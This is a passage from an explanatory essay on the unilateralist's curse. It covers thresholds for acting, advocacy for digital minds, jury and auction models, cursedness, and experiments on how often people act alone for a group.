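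The critics add that much already discourages people from acting independently. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments of the 1950s, many people gave wrong answers about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had done so. Dissenters have faced execution, prison and lawsuits, or have lost funding and promotions. Better ways of doing things are also very hard to find, and a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, most people understand the danger, and well-meaning individuals cause little of it. On this view, someone who opposes an initiative should explain what harm it would do instead of citing the curse.

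The historical examples are weaker evidence against the principle than they look, because few of them pass the six questions. Schindler and Tubman opposed people whose aims they rejected, and many who might have helped them held back out of fear. Petrov was the officer on duty, so few others could have made his decision, and he prevented a possible disaster. Other hospitals could try Semmelweis's handwashing, count the deaths and stop if it failed.

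The same test also rules out much of the evidence on the other side. Even Thomas Austin's release of rabbits fails it, because he released them for his own hunting. If true unilateralist situations are rare in history, historical examples can't refute the principle or show that it is often needed. They do count heavily against the cruder rule that nobody should do anything important without general agreement, which some people may have in mind when they cite the curse.

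Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies of their own.

People may remember the occasions when acting alone turned out well and forget the rest. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been more extreme but less frequent than the failures. This could explain why unilateralism looks better than it was, but rare, extreme successes can still outweigh common failures. If one attempt in twenty gains 100 and each of the other nineteen loses 2, the total is a gain of 62. Memory can also make acting alone look worse than it was. People remember Austin's import of rabbits to Australia but have largely forgotten the earlier, harmless ones. Nor can anyone remember the benefits that were lost because people conformed.

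A gambler can bet foolishly and win by luck. One objection is that nobody stays lucky over centuries of bets. Bostrom and colleagues reply, only in the working paper, that the bets may have been correlated, so that all those independent thinkers in effect made one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well.

The mathematics is sound. Someone with a 40% chance of winning each of a hundred equal, independent bets comes out ahead less than 2% of the time, but if all hundred depend on the same throw of the dice, the chance is 40%. The argument is less convincing as history, because the movement of the Earth, clean hands and the escape of slaves don't seem to depend on one throw. If they did, history would provide only one result, which would be weak evidence either way about whether acting alone is generally wise.

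**An offsetting bias.** The curse makes groups act too often, but excessive deference can offset it by making them act too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scholars of the past deferred far too much to authority, so the curse may have brought their behaviour closer to the ideal. This is the most plausible of the three replies. If past unilateralism turned out well by luck, people should still adopt the principle now. But if it worked because it offset excessive deference, and people still defer too much, adopting the principle could make things worse. The working paper compares this to replacing only one of a pair of old moccasins with a new boot.

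### If people still defer too much

The five-actor model, with independent normal errors, shows how much worse the outcome could be. Suppose half of all initiatives have a true value of −1 and half +1. An actor's action threshold is how good an initiative must look for them to go ahead. Suppose social pressure raises everyone's threshold from zero to 1, and all five actors then raise it to 2 to correct for the curse.

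| What holds each actor back | Harmful step: somebody takes it | Beneficial step: nobody takes it | Average loss per initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 0) | 58% | 0.01% | 0.29 |
| Social pressure (threshold 1) | 11% | 3% | 0.07 |
| Pressure and a correction (threshold 2) | 0.7% | 42% | 0.21 |

Pressure alone removes about three quarters of the loss. A deliberate correction of the same size would work equally well without the pressure, but adding it to the pressure triples the remaining loss. Actors can make a similar mistake by correcting twice. The rational actors in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, for instance, already allow for the others' restraint, so a further correction would be a second one.

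Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree for unilateralist situations. If so, a conscious rule to conform would add little there, although the same instinct would make people too conformist when only one person can act.

That would be quite a coincidence, since the right amount of caution depends on the number of actors and the spread of their errors. People also differ in how strongly they feel the pressure. If four of the five actors in the table have a threshold of 1 and the fifth feels no pressure, the chance of a harmful step rises from 11% to 23%. Pressure that restrains most people may therefore fail to restrain the one who would take the harmful step. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* makes the related point that people with a high tolerance for risk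 will take unilateral steps more often than others.

Whether this deference persists probably depends on the setting. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes and honours for being original and for getting there first. A scientist who keeps quiet about a discovery may lose the credit to a rival, so the pressure may well favour publication. An official who considers exposing misconduct is usually under pressure to keep quiet, and may lose their career by speaking out.

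Asking people privately what they would do if there were no penalty can show whether the penalty is what holds them back. If several would go ahead, their restraint is little evidence about the merits of the step, and an actor who treats it as proof that the step is a bad idea will be too cautious. In that case, it is better to reduce the penalty for honest disagreement before asking for more restraint, or at least at the same time. Bostrom and colleagues favour removing the bias towards acting alone and the bias towards conformity together, if possible.

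### Citing the curse against others

Powerful people can use the argument to restrain others while exempting themselves. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, makes this complaint about the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. He writes that if he wants to try something risky on his own, he has to beware of the curse and "build consensus". Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, the foundation that by his estimate directed about 90% of the movement's funding, gave $30 million to OpenAI. It also backed economic policy advocacy that, in his view, contributed to high inflation in the United States. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Sempere objects that insiders present such bets as good judgment.

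One reply is that the curse doesn't apply to a funder who is the only one able to make a grant. Suppose pressing a button would make all mosquitoes disappear. If a thousand thoughtful people have such a button and none has pressed it, their restraint is a reason not to press it. If only one person has a button, that person has no one else's restraint to learn from and can only judge pressing it on its merits. The OpenAI grant resembles the second case because hardly anyone else had both the money and the outlook to make it, whereas many people could start an inflammatory campaign group.

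The reply is right about the curse, provided that no other wealthy donors had considered the same grant and turned it down. But a lone decision-maker can still misjudge a step, and nobody else's judgment can correct the error. Sempere's underlying objection, that the movement's leaders aren't accountable to its members, also stands whether or not the curse applies. Leaders who cite the curse could reasonably work through the six questions in writing for their own largest decisions.

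The advice to "build consensus" is also much more demanding than the principle of conformity. If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic person decides, so a reviewer who warns an author about the curse may be just as subject to it. Suppose any one of five reviewers can stop a publication, and each judges it as the actors in the model do. If publishing would be beneficial (V* = +1), the chance that at least one reviewer wrongly stops it is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one of five authors would wrongly publish something equally harmful.

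### A worked case: advocacy for digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. The field concerned with them is small but growing. Its members held several events in early 2026, and they disagree about how soon to campaign in public.

In the main example of *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, AI companies announce a design that is more likely than earlier ones to produce systems that matter morally. Ten advocacy organisations consider whether to make the subject a national political issue. Waiting for better science is the right choice, and nine of them see this, but the tenth goes ahead. If each organisation judges such questions correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is only about 35%. The essay concludes that the field is vulnerable to the curse, but applying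 the six questions gives a more mixed result.

**Advocates only partly share a goal.** Most presumably want to prevent large-scale suffering, but some care mainly about the welfare of AI systems, while others want these systems to have legal rights and control over their own lives. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* describes a survey in which experts were unsure, and disagreed, about how protecting AI systems interacts with making AI safe for people. An organisation that campaigns early may be mistaken about the effects, or it may just weigh these aims differently.

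**Several able actors: yes.** Any of the organisations could begin a campaign or publicly attack companies that ignore the issue.

The argument's assumption that judgments are independent is only partly true. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* notes that the fields of AI safety and AI welfare share a community and funders, so ten organisations are unlikely to make ten independent judgments. If half the variance of their errors is shared, the chance that none goes wrong is about 60%, compared with 35% if their errors are independent.

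**Whether one actor is enough depends on the act.** A single organisation could probably make enemies for the whole field. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* also lists persuading governments to pass legislation as a unilateral step, but this is less convincing because a law needs the agreement of many people outside the field. A movement also depends on other people joining it.

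A clumsy campaign to protect digital minds could turn much of the public against the idea, and that would plausibly be hard to undo. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* warns that a narrow focus on protecting digital minds and giving them rights could provoke strong opposition from people who put humans first, and make it harder to assess AI systems fairly. But the effects of delay are plausibly hard to undo too. Good policies might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment, and some American states have already barred AI systems from legal personhood.

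It is doubtful that specialists are free of pressure to hold back. Most seem to think it is too early to legislate. Their agreement is good evidence for waiting if they reached that view separately. It is much weaker evidence if newcomers hold the view because the people who fund and employ them do, and in that case further pressure to conform could keep a good idea from being heard.

The unilateralist's curse is a serious reason for an organisation to hesitate before a confrontational campaign whose consequences would also affect others in the field. It is a weaker objection to lobbying for a law, and hardly an objection at all to research or to an essay arguing that the others are wrong.

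The essay mentions two complications that make the confrontational case worse than the model suggests. First, people tend to overrate their own ideas. Second, the organisations that make the most mistakes are more likely both to act wrongly and to carry out the plan badly, whereas in the model it makes no difference who acts.

Its suggested remedies include red teaming, in which people search a plan for flaws. If internal and external red teaming together reduced each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that none of the ten goes wrong would rise from about 35% to 74%. Those error rates are invented, and the calculation again assumes that the organisations' errors are independent. Red teaming is useful even if the situation turns out not to be a unilateralist one, because it also reduces the errors of a single organisation.

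## Correcting your own estimate when you cannot ask anyone

Someone in a true unilateralist situation may be unable to consult the others. According to Bostrom and colleagues, sufficiently rational actors can manage the curse anyway, because each can learn something about the others' estimates without hearing from them.

### The case in which the choice matters

Suppose five people could each publish a result. Any one of them can make it public, so each person's choice affects the outcome only if the other four hold back. A person in that position is pivotal. Each person should decide as if she were pivotal, however unlikely that is, because her choice makes no difference in any other case.

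Her choice changes the outcome only if the other four people who considered the initiative all hold back. They are more likely to do that if it is harmful than if it is beneficial, so if her choice matters, the initiative is probably worse than it looks to her.

Game theorists have used this reasoning to study how juries vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that requiring unanimity can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors. Each sees one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and wants to convict if the defendant is at least 70% likely to be guilty. One juror's evidence points to innocence. Under unanimity, her vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If they do so based on their own evidence, two of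 the three pieces point to guilt, which makes guilt 80% likely, so she should vote to convict against her own evidence.

A unilateralist situation is like a jury in which one vote is enough to convict. In that case, the same reasoning makes people more reluctant to act on their own evidence.

Economists use the term bid shading for when bidders reason this way and lower their bids to avoid the winner's curse. Many bidders shade too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites an experiment in which people bid 3.78 on average, where fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.00. An initiative has no price to lower, so an actor who wants to shade has to raise its threshold for acting.

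### How high the threshold should be

Calculating a threshold requires knowing both what initiatives are usually worth and how large the errors are. In their example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Each actor's reading is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

Since the errors vary as much as the true values do, half of a high reading is typically error. The best estimate is therefore half the reading, so a reading of 0.54 implies an expected value of only 0.27. A lone actor can ignore this correction and should go ahead on any reading above zero, because half of a positive number is still positive.

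If N actors all use the threshold T, somebody goes ahead unless every reading is below T. The expected result is the average of V* × (1 − F(T − V*)^N) over the possible values of V*, and the best threshold is the T that maximizes this average. At that threshold, an actor whose reading is exactly T, and who assumes that everyone else's is below T, expects the initiative to be worth nothing.

With two actors, the best estimate is the sum of their readings divided by three, because the assumption about typical initiatives counts as a third reading, of zero. An actor at the threshold has a reading of T and supposes that the other's reading is lower. For the expected value to be zero, the other's reading must average −T.

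This happens when T is 0.54:

1. A reading of 0.54 alone implies an expected value of +0.27.
2. The other actor's reading is then normally distributed around +0.27, with a standard deviation of about 1.22, and has a 59% chance of being below 0.54.
3. If it is below 0.54, it is −0.54 on average. The two readings cancel, and the expected value is zero.

Learning that the other actor held back therefore lowers the expected value by 0.27. An actor with a reading of 1 should also lower its estimate, from +0.50 to about +0.18, but should still go ahead.

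The threshold rises to 0.82 for three actors, 1.00 for four, 1.13 for five and 1.51 for ten. In this example it always equals the most likely value of the highest reading in the group. So an actor should go ahead only if the initiative looks better to them than it typically does to the group's most optimistic member.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the supposition both as having the highest estimate and as being the only one who wants to act. The two differ for an actor whose estimate is very high, but they coincide at the threshold for acting, so they lead to the same decision.

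With five actors, raising the threshold from zero to 1.13 cuts the chance that somebody takes a harmful step (V* = −1) from 58% to 8%. It also raises the chance that all five miss an equally beneficial step from about 0.01% to 5%. Averaged over every initiative that might come up, five actors who follow their readings achieve a value of 0.21 per initiative, less than the 0.28 that one of them would achieve deciding alone. If all five use the corrected threshold, they achieve 0.33, which is more than one actor would achieve alone and close to the 0.36 they would get by pooling all their readings. Perfect knowledge would give 0.40.

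People who can each block an initiative should make the opposite correction. If there are two of them, each should block it only if their reading is below −0.54, because a veto matters only when the other person would have let the initiative through.

### If the evidence is just yes or no

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adapts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model to a group of scientists who could each publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist privately sees a favourable or unfavourable sign, and every sign has the same probability of being right. The risky paper is published if at least one scientist writes it.

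Suppose there are three scientists and the signs are right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable sign starts out 75% sure that publication would be good. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent. If they follow their signs, their silence means both saw unfavourable ones. One of those cancels her sign, since all three are equally reliable, and the other leaves a 25% chance that publication would be good, so she should stay silent. With 15 scientists, the chance would be about one in 1.6 million.

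Following one's own sign is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing theirs alone. If everyone else does it, each scientist would do better to stop. (With only two scientists, the signs cancel exactly, and she has no reason to prefer either choice.)

A rule that everyone should always stay silent undermines itself. If the others would stay silent whatever they saw, the scientist learns nothing about their signs from their silence, so she is back to being 75% sure and should publish. But the others can reason the same way. If they would all publish on a favourable sign, their silence is again evidence that their signs were unfavourable, and she should stay silent.

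The way out of this regress is for each scientist to leave the decision partly to chance. A scientist who sees an unfavourable sign stays silent. One who sees a favourable sign publishes with a probability chosen so that the others' silence is just informative enough to leave her indifferent. Call this probability a. If publication would be good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75a. If it would be bad, the probability is 1 − 0.25a. Her own sign favours publication by 3 to 1, so the silence of all the others together has to count against it by 3 to 1:

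((1 − 0.25a) / (1 − 0.75a))^(N − 1) = 3

For 15 scientists, *a* is about 15%. The 14 silences together are then only as much evidence as one unfavourable sign, because people who would probably have stayed silent anyway reveal little by doing so.

The next table compares this with other ways the 15 could decide. A harmful publication and a missed benefit count as equally bad in every row except the third.

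| How the 15 decide | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own sign | 99% | practically never |
| Each publishes on a favourable sign about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| The same model, but each wants to be 70% sure | 12% | 67% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | under 2% | under 2% |

Chance prevents more than half of the harmful publications, but if good and bad papers are equally common, the group still makes the wrong decision about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a single scientist. Adding more scientists hardly changes the risk of harm, which levels off at about 42%, but raises the share of good papers missed to about 19%. A majority vote is far better because it uses all 15 signs, but these scientists can't communicate to hold one.

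In the third row, harm matters more. The confidence an actor needs before publishing equals the harm of a mistaken publication divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a good one. If the harm is a little over twice the benefit, the actor needs to be 70% sure, and a scientist with a favourable sign should publish only about 3.5% of the time. If the harm is more than three times the benefit, nobody should publish, because one sign can't make anyone more than 75% sure. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* has an equivalent result for juries. If one vote out of twelve is enough to convict, the evidence is 80% reliable and the jurors want to be 90% sure, they never convict anyone.

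Low stakes have the opposite effect. If three scientists have signs that are right 60% of the time and need to be only 10% sure that publication is good, each should publish whenever their own sign is favourable. Even if the other two saw unfavourable signs, publication would still have a 40% chance of being good.

In his 2012 report, Armstrong proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium, so no actor gains by abandoning it alone. But he also showed that if this strategy involves chance, any one actor can change its own odds without changing the expected result. One of the 15 scientists could publish on every favourable sign and do no harm on average, provided the other 14 kept to 15%. If all 15 did this, the group would return to the 99% in the first row. Relying on people to randomise in private therefore seems unwise, and few would want to explain that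 they released a dangerous result because of a random choice.

Armstrong adds that a group may do better by giving its members different roles, which identical actors cannot do if they can't communicate. The fourth row of the table is an example.

### Why strong evidence makes such a difference

The correction works much better with normal errors than with yes-or-no signs, because with normal errors one person's reading can be high enough to outweigh the restraint of any number of others. In the yes-or-no model, every scientist in favour has seen just one favourable sign, so a higher threshold can't separate stronger evidence from weaker. The only way to hold back some of them is at random.

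Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) give the general condition in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*. As the number of signals grows, the highest one comes to reveal the truth only if signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence that the value is high. Signals with normally distributed errors meet this condition, but yes-or-no signals don't.

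The fat-tailed errors that Bailey found in scientific measurements don't meet it either. Suppose an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, and errors follow the Student-t distribution used earlier. The strongest evidence for +1 is a reading of about 1.7, which favours it by roughly 7 to 1. A reading of 10 favours +1 by less than 2 to 1, because a reading that extreme almost certainly contains a large error whichever value is true. If errors were normal, a reading of 10 would make +1 almost certain.

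An actor who finds an initiative astonishingly good should therefore check for a mistake. The reasons for a high estimate are more useful than its size. A specific reason that the others probably haven't seen, such as a successful test of a countermeasure, might justify going ahead, but simply being more enthusiastic than they are would not.

### A question to ask instead

Few people can calculate a threshold for a real decision, but most can ask themselves a question that has much the same effect: **would I still act if I learned that everyone else able to do it had looked and declined?**

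If the answer is no, the actor should not go ahead, at least when the others are likely to have looked. Acting would change the outcome only in the case where the actor has admitted it would be a mistake.

Someone who would act even if the others had refused needs a reason that still holds given their refusal. "I have data that they don't" is such a reason, if it is true. "They are too cautious" could be another, but every overoptimistic actor would find it persuasive, so it needs separate evidence.

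The answer to this question depends on how the others decide. If they ask it too, some will hold back despite thinking the initiative is good, so their restraint is weaker evidence against it than if they had just followed their own estimates. In the normal example with two actors, the right threshold is 0.54 if the other actor also corrects for the curse, but 0.84 if the other would go ahead on any reading above zero. Someone who assumes the others are following their first impressions, when they have already corrected for the curse, will be too cautious.

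The answer should be the same whether the others decide before or after the actor does. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* reports a similar result for juries, in which later jurors may vote as they would have done if everyone had voted at once. They have already assumed that their vote is pivotal, so seeing the earlier votes tells them nothing new. The same goes for an actor who has already supposed that everyone else declined and then finds out that they did. (This holds only if the others decided for themselves.)

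### When the others' inaction is no evidence

The assumption that the others "looked and declined" is often only half true. They may have done nothing because they never considered the step, had no motive to take it, or feared punishment.

One person's inaction is evidence against an initiative only to the extent that inaction is more likely when the initiative is harmful than when it is good. The table below shows how much this matters to a scientist who has seen a favourable sign and knows that ten others could have published but didn't. Each sign is right 75% of the time, and unless the table says otherwise, anyone who saw a favourable sign would have published.

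| Why the other ten did nothing | How strongly one person's inaction counts against publishing | Chance that publishing is good |
|---|---|---|
| All ten looked and saw unfavourable signs | 3 to 1 | 0.005% |
| Each had a one-in-two chance of having looked | 1.4 to 1 | 9% |
| All ten looked, but only one in five would dare to publish | 1.12 to 1 | 50% |
| Each had a one-in-ten chance of having looked | 1.05 to 1 | 64% |
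| Nobody else looked | 1 to 1 | 75% |

The most common reason others haven't acted is probably that they never looked, particularly when the discovery is new. A laboratory that has just found a hazardous result may know of ten others with the equipment to find it, but have little idea how many have done so. If several of them have published closely related work that stops just short of the result, they are more likely to have seen it and kept quiet.

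Other people may also have considered the question long ago, when circumstances were different. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that the fission of uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. He rightly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that sharing the discovery was in the public interest, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Other physicists' silence in peacetime was weak evidence about what to do once the war had begun. Rotblat also could not know whether they were still silent, since they might have confided only in colleagues, as he did.

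People may decline to take a step because they would gain nothing from it or would lose by it, whatever its value to everyone. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues note that only four governments were thought to have the secret, and that each had decided not to reveal it. Those governments had an obvious military reason to keep it from rivals, so their silence is weaker evidence about the common good than the silence of four disinterested experts would be, though that doesn't show that the magazine was right.

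**They feared punishment.** Many officials had the clearance to read the Pentagon Papers, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of them did not think a leak would serve the common good. But an official who did think so would have risked prosecution and the end of a career by leaking them. The officials' inaction therefore resembles the third row of the table more than the first. Daniel Ellsberg could have asked himself whether he would still leak the papers if all the other officials had considered it and declined, and he could reasonably have answered yes.

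Complete silence can be a sign of pressure. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on collective verdicts, argues that when someone may have gained control of a panel of judges, it is hard to tell an honest unanimous verdict from a corrupted one. Its historical example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which in some circumstances trusted a verdict with dissenters more than a unanimous one.

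The same reasoning applies to the ten silent scientists. Even if publishing would be harmful, the chance that all ten would see unfavourable signs is only about 6%. If there is also a 20% chance that some common pressure would have silenced all ten whatever they saw, the chance that publishing is good rises from 0.005% to about 71%, because unanimous silence is much more likely under such pressure than from ten independent judgments. If one or two of the ten had spoken up in favour without being able to publish, the silence of the rest would more likely have reflected their own judgment of the merits.

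These exceptions are also convenient excuses, because someone keen to act can easily persuade themselves that the others are ignorant, selfish or afraid. It helps to look for people the excuse doesn't fit, such as retired colleagues who would have nothing to fear. If they have had the same information for years and have also done nothing, fear is unlikely to be the explanation.

### What the method demands

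People seldom know the numbers in this calculation, and the two-actor threshold of 0.54 is quite sensitive to them, as the following variations show.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| The other actor makes no correction | 0.84 |
| Half the variance of each actor's error is shared | 0.39 |
| There is only a 50% chance that the other actor has considered the initiative | 0.21 |
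| Initiatives of this kind are worth −0.5 on average | 0.89 |

In the last row, even a lone actor would need a reading of 0.50, because most initiatives of this kind are harmful. That 0.50 of the threshold is therefore not due to the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often carry out the full calculation. In a note to the working paper, they accept that real actors are likely to start from different assumptions, have overlapping information and be unsure how many others there are. One can include all this in the calculation, but it makes the model far more complicated.

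*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful. It argues that actors don't need identical starting assumptions for the main conclusion to hold, especially if their signals are accurate, and that many people already reason roughly this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) provides some support, finding that a large fraction of subjects voted against their own evidence when a verdict had to be unanimous.

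The hardest thing to know seems to be how the others are deciding. An actor can count laboratories and compare past estimates with results, but it can't observe whether the others have raised their thresholds. If they haven't, its extra caution protects the group only from its own mistakes. If five actors are considering a harmful step (V* = −1) and four of them follow their own readings, the chance that someone takes the step falls only from 58% to 50% when the fifth never goes ahead.

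A rough correction is still better than none in most of these cases. With two actors, someone who can't tell which row of the table applies would do reasonably well with a threshold of about 0.5, while zero is wrong in every row. An error in the correction does more harm when the others have probably not looked at all, because the correction then mostly prevents good initiatives.

All of this applies to actors who cannot talk to each other. The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model vote against their own evidence because they cannot otherwise take account of what the others have seen. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate, or if a split jury leads to a new trial, voting according to their own evidence can be rational. A scientist who can safely show the result to even one well-informed colleague does not have to guess that colleague's opinion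 of it.

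## Whether people make this correction

The most direct experiments suggest that most people who can act for a group are not cautious enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges decided what to do in an imagined case. In others, laypeople played games for money. Everyone able to act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model.

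Lewis and colleagues found that people often impose an event on the group when it looks only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more. But people also sometimes decline a step that looks good to them, to avoid being solely responsible if it turns out badly. The first habit is usually stronger, so people act too often. The second reduces the excess when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

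This evidence is still fairly new. The first author's CV on the NYU Stern website (2025) listed the study without a journal in March 2025.

### A game with two boxes

The fifth experiment was a game in which it is possible to calculate how cautious people should be. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt it as a computer simulation with these rules:

1. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize. Each is equally likely.
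2. Each player receives a private hint that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance of being right, from 51% to 100%.
3. Each player has a threshold, which is how reliable a hint towards B must be before that player imposes B.
4. The group opens B if even one player imposes it. Otherwise it opens A.

A lone player should impose B on any hint towards it, because even a 51% chance is better than 49%. With more players, the others' restraint is evidence that the prize is in A. If everyone uses the threshold t, a hint at the threshold favours B by t to 1 − t, and each player who holds back multiplies those odds by t/(2 − t). The best threshold for N players is the one at which the evidence balances:

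(t / (1 − t)) × (t / (2 − t))^(N − 1) = 1

This gives 67% for two players, 74% for three and 97% for fifty.

The next table compares the best thresholds with the ones people used when the prize was one cent. The thresholds people used are Baldava's rough approximations to the experimental data. The risks follow from the rules of the game if every player has the same threshold.

| Players | Best threshold | Threshold people used | Risk of wrongly imposing B, best threshold | Risk of wrongly imposing B, people's threshold |
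|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 12% | 45% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% | 6% | 93% |

Three players do about as well as possible without talking to each other. Fifty players would find the prize only 53% of the time, compared with 96% if they used the best threshold.

These players were much more careful than the actors in the original model, who would have imposed B on a 51% hint. Their mistake was to be about equally careful whether two or forty-nine other people could act. Their thresholds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points according to Baldava, and the players with the lowest thresholds cause most of the harm. Including that variation raises the risk with three players from 17% to about 21%.

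One remedy, which Baldava attributes to Lewis and colleagues, is to limit how many people can act. By the same arithmetic, letting only three of the fifty impose B would raise the chance of finding the prize from 53% to about 82%, even if nobody's judgment improved. That is still well below 96%, because the group would ignore the other 47 hints.

### Avoiding sole blame

Caution in this game could come from pivotal reasoning or from fear of blame, but the two should affect players' choices differently. A player who reasons correctly raises the threshold as the group grows and ignores the size of the prize, because either mistake loses the same prize. A player who fears blame should be more cautious when the prize is larger, and might be less cautious in a big group, since somebody else is likely to act too and share the responsibility.

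In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the threshold by 4.4 points, while going from three players to fifty raises it by only about 1 point. This looks more like fear of blame than a correction for group size. The increase is also far too small to protect a large group. With fifty players and a dollar at stake, the risk of wrongly imposing B is still about 83%.

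Someone who acts alone is easy to blame if things go badly, whereas the blame for a missed opportunity is spread over everybody who held back. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives two examples of how agreement from others protects people. A doctor who has recorded her colleagues' agreement with a diagnosis can better defend herself against regret and malpractice charges. Intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction still cite the consensus among agencies as their best excuse.

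If so, a colleague's approval could make someone more willing to act without improving the decision. A scientist who asks a friend to sign off on a risky paper may learn little, since the friend probably thinks the same way, but the scientist no longer has to face the consequences alone.

Responsibility aversion is therefore an unreliable substitute for correcting one's estimate. It can hold back someone who is the only person able to act and so has no curse to correct for. It should have little effect on someone who can act anonymously. It also depends on knowing that the stakes are high, and the person most eager to go ahead may well have underestimated the possible harm.

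Nor does being visibly pivotal always make people more careful. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, used one set of observational data and three laboratory experiments to study voters who could tip a group into a decision. They argue that this opportunity itself skews how people vote. A juror may find it hard to resist completing a verdict when the alternative is a hung jury. (That juror would be joining a majority, however, and a unilateralist often breaks with one.)

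### Ignoring what other people's choices reveal

Economists call the underlying mistake cursedness. A cursed person may correctly predict how often others will act, but neglects what those actions reveal about what the others know.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates the winner's curse with a game about two wallets. Alice and Bob each know only what is in their own wallet, and each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100. An auctioneer sells both wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the other's bid. Alice has $30, so she adds the $50 she expects Bob to have and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30, which means he has $15 on average. When she wins, she therefore gets $45 and pays $65 on average. If both had bid twice the contents of their own wallet, she would have paid $30 on average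 for the same $45. Real players tend to bid more like Alice did, by adding the average value of the other wallet to their own.

Eyster and Rabin's 2005 model measures the mistake with a number, χ. As Chen and colleagues explain, a person gives weight χ to what an action would be worth if other people's actions did not depend on what those people know, and weight 1 − χ to what it is really worth. A person is fully rational at χ = 0 and fully cursed at χ = 1.

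In a unilateralist situation, fully cursed actors behave exactly as Bostrom and colleagues assume. They infer nothing about the initiative's value from the others' restraint, so they act on any estimate above zero. A half-cursed actor (χ = 0.5) makes about half the correction. In the earlier example with two actors and normal errors, where the right threshold was 0.54, two half-cursed actors would use about 0.30.

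The box game results suggest that cursedness is only part of the explanation. A χ of about 0.65 would produce the 77% threshold people used with fifty players, but it would predict a threshold of about 63% with three players, where people used 76%. Something else made the small groups more careful, possibly the responsibility aversion that Lewis and colleagues describe. This inference is rough because the thresholds are approximate, and it assumes that players know how the others behave.

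That last assumption is awkward, because people who have watched others long enough to predict them ought to have noticed their own harmful mistakes. *Cursed Rationalizability* drops it. The paper starts with every action a player could take, then repeatedly deletes those that would not be a cursed person's best response to any belief about what the others might still do. Cursedness can explain the remaining actions without requiring anyone to predict the others correctly.

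One of its examples can be described as a market that is good with probability 3/4. An insider knows whether it is good and enters only if it is. A second player, who doesn't know, gains 1 by entering alongside the insider. If she enters without the insider, she loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one.

- She should reason that the insider stays out only when the market is bad. Entering is then worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −0.5, so she should stay out.
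- If she is cursed, she knows that the insider stays out a quarter of the time, but thinks that the market would probably still be good. She therefore expects to lose only 2 on average in that case. Entering seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = +0.25, so she enters.

Thinking harder about what the insider will do doesn't help her, because she has already predicted it correctly. *Cursed Rationalizability* shows that no number of rounds of cursed reasoning rules out entering, whereas in a rival theory, where people just stop reasoning too soon, one more step would keep her out. Likewise, a fully cursed unilateralist will act on any favourable estimate, whatever they expect the others to do, as long as there is some chance that nobody else acts.

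The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' own past bids. The results also suggest that false beliefs about opponents are not the main problem for cursed bidders.

### Experience, hints and feedback

Research reviewed in *Cursed Rationalizability* found that bidders keep making this mistake, the winner's curse, despite high stakes, public information and moderate experience in the laboratory, and that it fades only among "super-experienced" bidders.

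Professional experience may not carry over to a new setting either. Dyer and colleagues (1989) found that construction firm managers who bid for real contracts did no better than students in laboratory auctions. *Cursed Rationalizability* suggests that the managers had useful rules of thumb for construction contracts but did not apply them to an unfamiliar auction. Dyer and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse is likely to be strongest in new markets and in markets where bidders come and go too quickly to learn.

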